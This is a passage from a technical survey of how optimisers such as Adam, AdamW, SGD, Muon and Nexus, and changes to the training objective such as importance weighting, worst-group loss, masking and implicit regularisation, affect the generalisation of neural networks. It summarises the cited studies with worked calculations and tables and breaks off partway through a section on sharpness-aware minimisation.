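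Adam moves every weight by about $\eta$ per step, however small the gradient. The feature involves one weight, so the network's response to it grows by about $\eta$ per step. Suppose a noise patch has 100 non-zero entries with a typical size of 0.1, in positions that no other example uses. Adam moves all 100 weights, so the response to that patch grows by about $100\times0.1\times\eta=10\eta$ per step. The network therefore learns the noise ten times faster than the feature.

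Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. All examples of a class push the weight for their shared feature in the same direction, but only one example pushes the weights for its own noise, so the network learns the feature first.

With Adam, once the network responds strongly to the noise patches, the faint wrong-signed copies dominate the gradient of the feature weight and reverse its sign. A new image has different noise, so what the network memorised does not help classify it, and the feature now counts towards the wrong class. Weight decay matters only late in training, when it keeps each network near the solution it has already found.

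In a simulation with 200 training examples, Zou and colleagues trained one network with Adam and another with SGD. Both reached zero training error, but the test error was 88.4% with Adam and zero with SGD. Zou and colleagues chose the data to expose this difference, and equal training error does not guarantee equal training loss. The simulation shows that weight decay does not always make optimisers generalise equally well, but it does not show how often they differ on real data.

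### Small batches change the outcome

Zou and colleagues' proof uses the full training set at every step. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also analyses small batches, using the same kind of data and network. With suitable weight decay, Adam and AdamW both reached a test error close to zero when batches were small, but both ended with high test error when batches were large.

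A rough calculation with the numbers above shows why. Suppose there are 200 training examples, the batch size is one, and each step is $\eta$ times the sign of the current gradient, which Tang and colleagues prove is a good approximation under their assumptions. A given noise patch now appears once in 200 steps, so the response to it grows on average by $10\eta/200=0.05\eta$ per step. Each class has half the examples, which all push its feature weight in the same direction, so the response to the feature grows by about $0.5\eta$ per step. This is ten times as fast as the response to the noise patch, and weight decay removes much of the remaining noise.

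Tang and colleagues also trained two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, and test error rose sharply at large batch sizes with both Adam and AdamW. Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass through the data, so the rise could come from either overfitting or slower fitting. Still, the result agrees with Min's finding that small batches delay overfitting on repeated text.

The theory implies that Adam with an L2 penalty tolerates less decay than AdamW. In the experiments, Adam's test error rose drastically at coefficients above 0.05, while AdamW still worked well at 0.5. Comparing the two at the same coefficient may therefore reflect the choice of coefficient more than any difference between the optimisers.

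### The case against Adam

The dispute over real networks began before these proofs. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues argued that Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp generalise worse than SGD. These three methods are called adaptive because they divide each weight's gradient by a measure of how large that gradient has been in the past.

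One constructed example is a linear classifier with more features than training examples. The first feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, so it is enough for perfect predictions. The next two are always 1 and do not help distinguish the classes. Each example also has features that no other example shares. A positive example has one such feature, and a negative example has five.

Starting from zero, the adaptive methods give every useful or useless feature a weight of the same size, $\tfrac14$, with a sign that depends on whether the feature goes with positive or negative labels in the training set. Gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, the results are:

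| Method | Weight on the label feature | Weight on each constant feature | Score of a new positive example | Score of a new negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.94 |
| Adaptive methods | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The adaptive methods give every new example a positive score, so they put all of them in the positive class. On the training set, the private features had corrected this mistake. If 40% of new examples are negative, the adaptive methods have an error of 40%, while gradient descent has an error of zero. The formula printed in the paper contains a small arithmetic mistake, which changes the weights slightly but not the conclusion.

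This example is convex, so by the theorem of Zou and colleagues, even a small L2 penalty would eventually bring both methods to the same solution. It shows that adaptive steps can lead to a bad solution among those that fit the training data exactly, but an engineer who uses weight decay and trains for long enough would not see the failure.

In experiments closer to practice, Wilson and colleagues trained networks on four tasks, with five random starts for each method. They tuned the initial learning rate and the schedule for lowering it, and left the other optimiser settings at their defaults.

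| Task | Result on new data | Result on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | SGD 7.65% errors, best adaptive method 9.60% | Adaptive methods also worse by the 100th pass |
| *War and Peace*, predicting characters | SGD had the lowest loss, RMSProp was close behind | Some RMSProp settings fitted better than SGD but gave erratic test results |
| Grammatical analysis, predicting each step | Best score 91.24 for SGD, 91.11 for Adam | Adam with default settings fitted best |
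| Grammatical analysis, rating candidate analyses | SGD best, Adam worst | Adam among the best |

The large gap on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about generalisation, because the adaptive methods also ended with a worse fit to the training data. The last task is much stronger evidence, because Adam fitted the training set about as well as any method but did worst on new sentences. In the third task the difference was small, and Adam reached its best score after 6 passes, while SGD needed 18 to match it. Adam then kept improving on the training set but not on new sentences, which early stopping would have prevented.

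### The reply: Adam can imitate SGD

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi et al., 2019) replied that such rankings depend on which settings the researchers tune. One of Adam's settings is $\epsilon$, a constant added to $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ in the denominator of its step, which engineers usually leave at a tiny value such as $10^{-8}$. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than the gradients, the denominator is almost the same for every weight. The step is then close to $-(\eta/\epsilon)\,\hat m_t$, which is SGD with momentum and a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$, apart from a constant factor. For example, if two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, Adam with the usual $\epsilon$ moves both by the same amount. With $\epsilon=100$, it moves the first 99 times as far as the second, while SGD would move it 100 times as far.

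SGD with momentum is a limiting case of Adam, so with a thorough enough search over all its settings, Adam cannot do worse than SGD on whatever measure the search uses. Choi and colleagues tested whether this holds with a realistic amount of tuning. They used tens to hundreds of runs per optimiser to search over the learning rate and its schedule, the momentum and averaging constants, and $\epsilon$. For several image networks, they also tuned weight decay. Across the image and language tasks in their main comparison, a more general optimiser never did worse than its special cases, within the margin of error. The best value of $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude between tasks.

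Choi and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wilson and colleagues with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, Adam and RMSProp again had higher test error than SGD. All the optimisers reached nearly the same test error after momentum and $\epsilon$ were tuned as well.

That last result is weaker evidence about Adam than it seems. The final search range for Adam's $\epsilon$ ran from $10^6$ to $10^{10}$, so the tuned version was effectively SGD with momentum. In a more informative test, run in their own training program, they left $\epsilon$ and the other optimiser constants at the values Wilson and colleagues had used, and tuned only the learning rate and a different schedule for lowering it. This also equalised the test errors, so in this test an Adam that still adapted its steps generalised about as well as SGD.

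Wilson and colleagues showed that Adam with mostly default settings, as many engineers used it, can do worse than SGD. Choi and colleagues showed that adaptive steps do not necessarily cause this gap. They did not repeat the grammatical analysis tasks, which gave Wilson and colleagues their best evidence, and they did not compare optimisers at matched training loss. Their argument also applies to the artificial images of Zou and colleagues, whose version of Adam has no $\epsilon$. With a large enough $\epsilon$, Adam would learn the feature there too.

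AdamW also changed the practical side of the dispute by rivalling SGD on CIFAR-10.

### Equal pretraining loss, different results elsewhere

Language models trained in a single pass have almost no generalisation gap, so two optimisers that reach the same training loss also reach almost the same test loss. The choice of optimiser can still affect results on other kinds of data.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, designed a method to do this. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and program code, and the weights that minimise the average loss may be far from the best weights for each source. Suppose that every source has a loss of the form $\frac a2\lVert w-w_k\rVert^2+c$, and that the best weights $w_k$ vary between sources with variance $\sigma^2$. After training on $K$ sources, the expected loss on a new one exceeds the expected training loss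 by

$$\frac{a\sigma^2}{K}.$$

With $a=1$ and ten sources, the excess is 0.1 if $\sigma^2=1$ and 0.001 if $\sigma^2=0.01$. The training loss can be the same in both cases if the floor $c$ is higher in the second.

Nexus tries to bring the best weights of the sources closer together. Instead of averaging the gradients of several batches, it takes a small step on a copy of the model for each batch in turn, and gives the total movement to AdamW as if it were the gradient. Because the copy has already moved, each new gradient depends on the earlier ones. For two losses with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and matrices of second derivatives $H_1$ and $H_2$, a first step of size $\gamma$ along $g_1$ changes the second gradient to about $g_2-\gamma H_2g_1$. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

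$$g_1+g_2-\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(H_2g_1+H_1g_2\right)=\nabla\!\left(L_1+L_2-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,g_1^\top g_2\right).$$

The extra term favours weights at which the gradients agree, so a step that helps one batch also helps the other. Because Nexus uses normalised gradients, the term favours a small angle between them. The method therefore slightly changes the objective, although its training procedure looks like a change of optimiser.

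The team trained language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The largest gave these results, where the last two columns are averages over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming:

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Method | Loss on new pretraining text | Loss on other text | Loss on the tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 1.606 | 1.302 | 1.633 | 37.1% |
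| Standard | Nexus | 1.602 | 1.290 | 1.601 | 40.3% |
| Twice as long | AdamW | 1.591 | 1.293 | 1.623 | 38.0% |
| Twice as long | Nexus | 1.588 | 1.281 | 1.593 | 41.7% |
| Cosine schedule | AdamW | 1.526 | 1.255 | 1.572 | 41.0% |
| Cosine schedule | Nexus | 1.528 | 1.250 | 1.541 | 43.4% |

The loss on the tests fell by about 0.03 in all three comparisons, many times the difference in pretraining loss. The improvement in accuracy grew with model size, from 0.8 points for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest.

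Individual scores are less reliable. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Nexus raised accuracy from 44% to 59% in the standard run and from 54% to 62% in the longer one, but accuracy fell from 60% to 59% with the cosine schedule. AdamW's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, dropped from 32.8% to 23.4% when training lasted twice as long, which suggests that scores vary a lot by chance.

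Nexus used AdamW's settings, including its weight decay, and Chen and colleagues tuned only the size $\gamma$ of the small steps. Too large a value undid the benefit. At $\gamma=0.4$, the pretraining loss rose to 1.622 and accuracy fell to 37.7%. Normalising the gradients without the small steps did not help.

The improvement is more certain than its cause. The distance between the pretrained weights and the best nearby weights for each test changed by less than 3%. The gradients for GSM8k agreed slightly less with those of the pretraining text, although GSM8k had the largest gain in the standard run.

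### Muon and AdamW at the same loss

The same experiments contain the most direct comparison of Muon and AdamW. Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, close to the improvement from Nexus. When Chen and colleagues plotted the loss on the tests against the pretraining loss at successive points in training, the curves for Muon and AdamW nearly coincided. The two optimisers performed almost equally well on the tests at a given pretraining loss, and Muon did better because it reached a lower pretraining loss.

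Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) viewed Muon more favourably in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained a residual network and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, for 100 and 300 passes. They also trained language models with 124 and 354 million weights on web text. They then added noise, blur and similar corruption to the photographs, and typing errors to the text.

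On the damaged photographs, Muon had the highest average accuracy with both image networks, although SGD was slightly better with the residual network on two of the four groups of corruption. On the damaged text, Muon had lower perplexity than Adam for every type of error at both model sizes.

These comparisons matched the amount of training but not the training loss. Muon usually reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps, and a model that predicts clean text better will probably also predict misspelt text better. Chen and colleagues' curves overlap, which suggests that the lower loss could explain much of the result for language. Ruan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every optimiser, but tuned weight decay only for the vision transformer and used none for the language models.

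They did match the training loss in a theoretical model, a one-layer classifier whose classes form blocks, as breeds of dog do. Each input has a component of strength $a$ that it shares with its block and a component of strength $b$ that is specific to its class. Training separates the blocks more strongly than the classes within them, by a ratio of

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\frac{\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}}{b}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b},$$

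where $n$ is the number of classes per block. With $a=b$ and ten classes per block, the ratio is about 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam.

At equal training loss, Muon's more even separation gives the correct class a larger average margin over the highest-scoring wrong class when there are many blocks and many classes. A larger margin should make predictions more robust to corrupted inputs. However, the model has no separate test examples, so this result does not prove that Muon generalises better.

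### Learning every feature at once

Muon's even treatment of features can also be a disadvantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares Muon mainly with SGD, which tends to learn a simple solution first and add complexity later.

In a two-layer linear network that starts from tiny weights, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first. A pattern of strength $s$ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$, so learning it takes a time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified version of Muon, without momentum, increases all patterns at the same speed. Both layers grow in proportion to time $t$, so their product grows as $t^2$. A pattern is therefore complete after a time proportional to $\sqrt s$, and weaker patterns finish first. For patterns of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one, while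 simplified Muon takes twice as long to learn the strong one.

The order matters if the first patterns reveal a structure that the rest of the task shares. One experiment tested this with a small network that had seven input sources and seven output types. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but the network always had to map a given number to the same vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output.

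SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these 14 combinations perfectly, so their training losses matched at practically zero. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other 35, because its shared layer had learned a common representation of the four numbers. The network trained with simplified Muon had mostly memorised the separate combinations and generalised poorly to new ones. The comparison did not include AdamW, so it gives little evidence about which of the two usual optimisers for language models would do better.

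Which optimiser better avoids misleading features depends on the data. In a second experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was the stronger feature, and SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned it first and Muon did better.

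This helps reconcile the experiment with the findings of Ruan and colleagues. Muon learns weak features that SGD would leave until later. That is useful if the new data depend on those features, and harmful if learning them early keeps the network from finding a simpler rule.

### After further training

An optimiser's effect may also appear only when someone adapts the model to new data. Ruan and colleagues froze their image networks and trained linear classifiers on their outputs to recognise satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Networks pretrained with Muon matched or outperformed those pretrained with other optimisers in all eight combinations of network and data set. They also fine-tuned the language models on three collections of instructions, always using Adam so that only the pretraining optimiser differed. The models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity each time.

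As with the damaged inputs, Muon may have done better only because it started from a lower pretraining loss. The language models were also trained without weight decay, and Han and colleagues found that strong decay during pretraining can improve results after fine-tuning. Muon's advantage might therefore shrink or grow if each optimiser used the decay that suits it best.

Ruan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to more varied features. They measured variety by the effective rank of a layer's activations, roughly the number of independent directions the activations use. In the vision transformer, it averaged 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. Yet the transformer pretrained with Adam transferred better than the one pretrained with SGD, despite its lower effective rank. For the residual network, SGD did better than Adam. Effective rank may contribute to transfer, but it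 cannot fully explain it.

### What the comparisons held equal

The experiments on real photographs and text differ a great deal in what they controlled:

| Comparison | New data | Matched loss | Weight decay | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive methods and SGD, Wilson and colleagues | Same source | No, but Adam fitted well in the grammar tasks | Not tuned | SGD |
| Adam and SGD, Choi and colleagues | Same source | No | Tuned for three of five image networks | Equal, or Adam |
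| Nexus and AdamW, Chen and colleagues | Other text and tests | Yes, within 0.004 | Copied from AdamW | Nexus |
| Muon and AdamW, Chen and colleagues | Tests | Yes, throughout training | From an earlier search | Equal |
| Muon and Adam, Ruan and colleagues | Damaged inputs | No | Tuned for one of four models | Muon |
| Muon and Adam, Ruan and colleagues | After further training | No | Tuned for one of four models | Muon |

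None of these studies compares Muon with AdamW at the same training loss, on new examples from the same source, after many passes over the data. An effect on overfitting would matter most in that setting. The image runs of Akhtar and colleagues came closest, with many passes and separately tuned weight decay, but they matched the amount of data rather than the training loss. Plotting test loss against training loss after every pass, as Erhan and colleagues did for pre-training, would show whether Muon's lower test loss came from better generalisation or only from fitting the training data more closely.

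## Whether a changed objective can be separated from regularisation

Comparisons of optimisers usually hold the training objective fixed. An engineer can also keep the optimiser and change the objective, for instance so that rare examples count for more, but often can't credit any gain to the new objective without considering weight decay, dropout and early stopping. Some objectives hardly change the final network unless a regulariser keeps it from fitting every example, while others are regularisers themselves. Some preferences can also enter training either as a term in the objective or as a by-product of the optimiser's steps.

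### Weights on the examples

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a fixed number:

$$L_\omega(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\omega_i\,\ell_i(w).$$

Importance weighting is the classic correction when new data contain the same kinds of example as the training data, but in different proportions. If dogs make up 10% of the training pictures and 50% of the new ones, each dog gets a weight of 5. A small model cannot fit every picture, so the weights influence which mistakes it makes, but a large network may not make any. If the individual losses $\ell_i$ are non-negative and the weights are positive, the weighted loss $L_\omega$ is zero exactly when every $\ell_i$ is zero, so weighting does not change which solutions have zero loss.

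Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the network assigned more test pictures to the more heavily weighted class. After 1,000 passes through the data, the class weights no longer had any clear relation to its predictions. The same happened with Adam, and with BERT on paraphrase recognition. BERT normally needs three or four passes for such a task, but with the most uneven weights its predictions took more than 100 to settle.

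An L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 restored some of the weights' influence, while dropout at a rate of 0.5 did not. Batch normalisation also preserved some influence in a residual network, but Byrd and Lipton could not identify why. They find the L2 remedy awkward because the effect of a weight then depends on a penalty coefficient that is unrelated to the proportions in the new data.

Removing examples had a different effect from reweighting them. When the team deleted most of the pictures of one class, the network favoured the other class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. Vo (2025) repeated these experiments on a small scale in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, and the weights lost their effect after about 230 passes. An L2 penalty again restored some of their effect when the two classes were equally common in the training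 set, but it made no difference on unbalanced data, where an engineer would want weighting.

### Why the weights fade

As in the grokking experiments, a network that has fitted its training set can keep lowering the cross-entropy by enlarging its weights. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let $\rho$ be the length of its weight vector. Let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$, meaning the score for the right class when the vector has length 1. For large $\rho$ the loss on the example is about $e^{-\rho m_i}$, and an importance weight changes it to

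$$\omega_i\,e^{-\rho m_i}=e^{-\rho\left(m_i-\frac{\ln\omega_i}{\rho}\right)} .$$

Weighting an example by 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $4.6/\rho$ from its margin. This correction shrinks towards zero as $\rho$ grows during training.

Suppose a classifier must divide a total margin of 1 between two groups, one of which has a weight of 100. The loss has either the exponential tail of cross-entropy or a tail that falls only as $1/(\rho m)$.

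| Length of the weight vector | Margins with an exponential tail (heavy group, light group) | Margins with a $1/(\rho m)$ tail (heavy group, light group) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.91, 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.91, 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.91, 0.09 |

An L2 penalty or early stopping keeps $\rho$ finite, so the weights still matter at the end of training. Dropout does not necessarily limit $\rho$, because its penalty can stay bounded however large the weights become.

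Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general result for linear classifiers that can separate the training data. Gradient descent approaches the direction that maximises the smallest margin whatever the importance weights, which change only the speed. Their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A run of ordinary length may therefore end while the weights still have a noticeable effect. If the classifier cannot separate the data, the weights permanently affect the solution.

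The early effect can be useful. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10, in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. Without loss weights, the network could tell the common digits apart after about 40 steps but needed 183 for the rare ones. With loss weights inversely proportional to frequency, it learned all four together by about step 70.

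They explain this with a two-layer linear model, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the labels. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, the distinction between two common classes is $\sqrt R$ times as strong as that between two rare ones. Weighting each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its size makes the model learn both distinctions equally fast. The weighted and unweighted versions end at the same solution, so in this model the new objective affects the result only if training stops early.

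Ordinary training can sometimes make reweighting unnecessary. In their theory of training with weight decay, Wang and colleagues bound one part of the test error by the training loss times an imbalance factor, which is large when some training examples represent much more of the population than others. Reweighting removes this factor, but training long enough on the unweighted loss can also compensate for it by making the loss smaller.

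### Losses that keep the weights

The last column of the table shows an alternative to regularisation. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the score. Gradient descent then converges to a direction that depends on the importance weights, even without a penalty or early stopping.

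They also proved that this can help on new data, for two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions. When the power is 1 and the common class is $\tau$ times as large as the rare one, giving the rare examples a weight of about $\tau^3$ makes the test error on balanced data go to zero as the data grow. For a tenfold imbalance that weight is 1,000, whereas the classic correction would be 10. The maximum-margin solution has an error of at least one eighth in the same setting. In experiments on unbalanced image datasets, models trained with the new weighted loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy.

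Only some other changes to the loss still have an effect after long training. Adding a constant $c$ to an example's score turns $e^{-z}$ into $e^{-c}e^{-z}$, which is just another importance weight, so its effect fades in the same way. Multiplying the score by a constant has a lasting effect because it changes the margin the example is trained to reach. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes a loss of this kind, called vector scaling, as a way to avoid the failure of weighting in large models.

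A new objective can therefore work without regularisation, provided it changes which of the solutions that fit the training data perfectly training tends to reach. Most importance weighting used in practice does not change this, because it is applied to cross-entropy.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, changed the objective more radically. Instead of the average loss, they minimised the average loss of whichever group currently had the highest:

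$$\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(w),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the network had to recognise blond hair, and the groups were the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Blond men were the smallest, with 1,387 of 162,770 pictures. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell water birds from land birds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird against a land background. A network can do well on average by relying on gender or background, but then fails on the rare groups.

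The table gives accuracy on new pictures from the worst group:

| Regularisation | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, worst-group loss | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

On CelebA, changing the objective alone had no effect on accuracy for the worst group, and strengthening the penalty alone reduced it slightly. Doing both raised it by almost 46 points. Under standard regularisation, the network fitted practically every training picture, so a low average loss also meant a low loss on the worst group. When the penalty coefficient was raised from 0.0001 to 0.1, the network could no longer fit them all perfectly. The network trained on the average loss then reached only 40.4% accuracy on the worst group's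 training pictures, compared with 93.4% for the network trained on the worst-group loss.

The first Waterbirds row does not fit this explanation. Both networks classified every training picture correctly, but the one trained on the worst-group loss did 17 points better on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two objectives as performing similarly under standard regularisation and do not discuss this exception. The losses can still differ when accuracy is perfect, and the network trained on the worst-group loss may have fitted the groups in a different order, which can affect the solution that training reaches.

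The kind of regularisation matters too. The team also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the misleading clue. Stronger L2 penalties did not help on this task, but with early stopping, the worst-group objective reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for the average loss.

Even strongly regularised networks overfitted small groups more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size, to each group's loss before taking the maximum, as a rough estimate of its generalisation gap. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.06 to that of a group of 1,000, so training concentrates more on the small group. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Because the changed objective includes a correction for overfitting,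 it is hard to separate from regularisation.

### Objectives that regularise

That boundary is even less clear for a method from 2026 that helps language models trained repeatedly on the same text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second loss, computed on a copy $\tilde x$ of the text with some tokens masked:

$$L(x)+0.4\,L(\tilde x).$$

The share of masked tokens varies at random between zero and one half. The model still predicts the next token in both copies, and after training it takes unmasked text as input.

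In a linear model, masking the inputs adds the same kind of penalty on squared contributions as dropout, so the second loss also regularises. Xu and colleagues give a related explanation for language models. A large model can predict a training text from details that occur only in that text. Masking sometimes hides those details, so the model also has to learn patterns that help with other texts.

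The masked loss improved on a demanding baseline that already had dropout and carefully tuned weight decay, so masking does something those two had not already done. With 100 million unique tokens, it lowered the validation loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317, averaged over five random seeds. It helped with every seed and at every model size, though the gain for a model with 72 million parameters was only about 0.006. With settings chosen on ordinary text, it also lowered the loss on program code at all five sizes.

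The gain from masking is small compared with that from decay. For a model with 664 million parameters, tuning the decay, learning rate and number of passes together lowered the loss from 3.82 to 3.37, and adding masking lowered it to 3.33. Extrapolating to infinitely large models, the team estimates that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text at 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times as much at 100 million. The most striking test result is a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is weak evidence because guessing would give 50%.

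Masking also requires a second forward pass at every step. The baseline for the largest model did best with 16 epochs, the most tried, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared several ways of altering the training text. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 passes or more, and always tested it on normal next-token prediction.

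| Change during training | Lowest validation loss | Passes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move a middle passage to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, mostly one | 3.870 | 60 |
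| Replace 15%, and predict mostly one ahead | 3.995 | 44 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half, and predict mostly one ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Most of the changes delayed overfitting, as a regulariser would. Random replacement and varied prediction distances each worked well alone, but together they barely improved on the baseline, probably because predicting a more distant token needs an intact context, which replacement damages. Reducing the replacement rate to 5% and reversing half of the sequences gave the best result. Chen and colleagues say that moving a middle passage to the end provides essentially no benefit, but their figures show that the loss reached a lower minimum than the baseline before rising steeply.

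They describe the loss function as unchanged because they altered only the inputs and targets. But training minimises the average loss over all the random alterations, which differs from the loss on the original text. One could classify the method as data augmentation, a new objective or regularisation.

This study does not show how much of the gain from masking would remain with stronger weight decay. It used a coefficient of 0.033 throughout, while the best values for repeated text are often 10 to 100 times larger. Masking improved the loss by 0.105 here, but by at most about 0.03 elsewhere when added to strong weight decay. The models and tokenisers differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that masking and weight decay partly have the same effect.

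### What finite steps add to the loss

Training can also favour some solutions over others without any change to the written objective. In 2021, David Barrett and Benoit Dherin showed that gradient descent with steps of ordinary size behaves as if the loss had an extra term.

With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow the path $\dot w=-\nabla L(w)$. Real steps leave this path. To find a loss $\tilde L$ whose smooth path does pass through the actual steps, expand that path over a time $\eta$:

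$$w(\eta)=w-\eta\nabla\tilde L+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla^2\tilde L\,\nabla\tilde L+\dots$$

This should equal the actual step, $w-\eta\nabla L$. Matching the terms up to $\eta^2$ gives

$$\nabla\tilde L=\nabla L+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla^2L\,\nabla L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde L=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 ,$$

because the gradient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ is $2\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$. Gradient descent thus avoids regions where the loss is steep, more strongly at higher learning rates. For the loss $\frac12w^2$ and $\eta=0.1$, a step multiplies $w$ by 0.9. The smooth path of the original loss would multiply it by 0.9048 over the same time, and that of the modified loss by 0.9003.

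The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not rule out any minimum, but it affects which one training reaches. Suppose a model predicts $ab\,x$ and is trained on one example with $x=1$ and target 1. The loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, which is zero for every pair with $ab=1$. On the smooth path of the original loss, the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ never changes, but a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies it by $1-\eta^2(ab-1)^2$. While the error is 1, a learning rate of 0.1 removes 1% of the imbalance per step, so the run ends with weights closer in size than those on the smooth path.

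Samuel Smith and colleagues showed in 2021 that with small batches, the corresponding term is $\eta/4$ times the average squared length of the *batch* gradients. That average equals $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ plus the variance of the batch gradients, so SGD also favours weights at which different batches have similar gradients. Zhang and Xu's term for dropout has the same form, with random masks in place of batches.

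### Moving the preference into the objective

If SGD's advantage over full-batch training came from this hidden term, full-batch training with the term added explicitly should do as well as SGD. Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a residual network on CIFAR-10. SGD reached 95.7% accuracy after 300 passes through the data, while full-batch training, with one step per pass, reached only about 75% after the same number of passes.

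Poor optimisation caused most of that deficit. Training for ten times as many steps raised accuracy to about 87%, and clipping the gradients raised it to nearly 94%. An explicit penalty on the gradients of small groups of images, together with some further tuning, closed the remaining gap to SGD. Small batches were not necessary for good generalisation in this network, and at most about the last two percentage points depended on SGD's implicit bias.

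The strength of SGD's implicit preference is tied to the learning rate and batch size, while the coefficient of an explicit penalty can be set independently. However, the explicit penalty requires extra computation that SGD avoids. Comparing optimisers on "the same objective" can also be unfair, because SGD implicitly applies an additional penalty that has to be added explicitly to full-batch training.

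For linear classifiers and a broad class of losses, unpenalised gradient descent approaches exactly the direction obtained by minimising the loss under a limit on the length of the weights and then relaxing the limit. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues used this result, from Ziwei Ji and colleagues, to find the limiting direction for their heavier-tailed loss. The classifier is the same whether the limit on the weights is an explicit constraint or a property of the path that gradient descent takes.

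### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues published in 2021, is hard to classify even in principle. It minimises the highest loss within a small distance $r$ of the current weights:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le r}L(w+\varepsilon).$$

To approximate this, each step of SAM computes the gradient $g$, moves a copy of the weights uphill by $r\,g/\lVert g\rVert$, and computes a second gradient there. SGD or Adam then applies the second gradient to the original weights. In code, SAM therefore looks like an optimiser wrapped around another one, although it is defined as a new objective.

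Expanding the loss shows which solutions SAM prefers. Away from a minimum, the inner maximum is about $L(w)+r\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert$, which resembles the hidden term of gradient descent but with a strength that does not depend on the learning rate. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and the maximum is about

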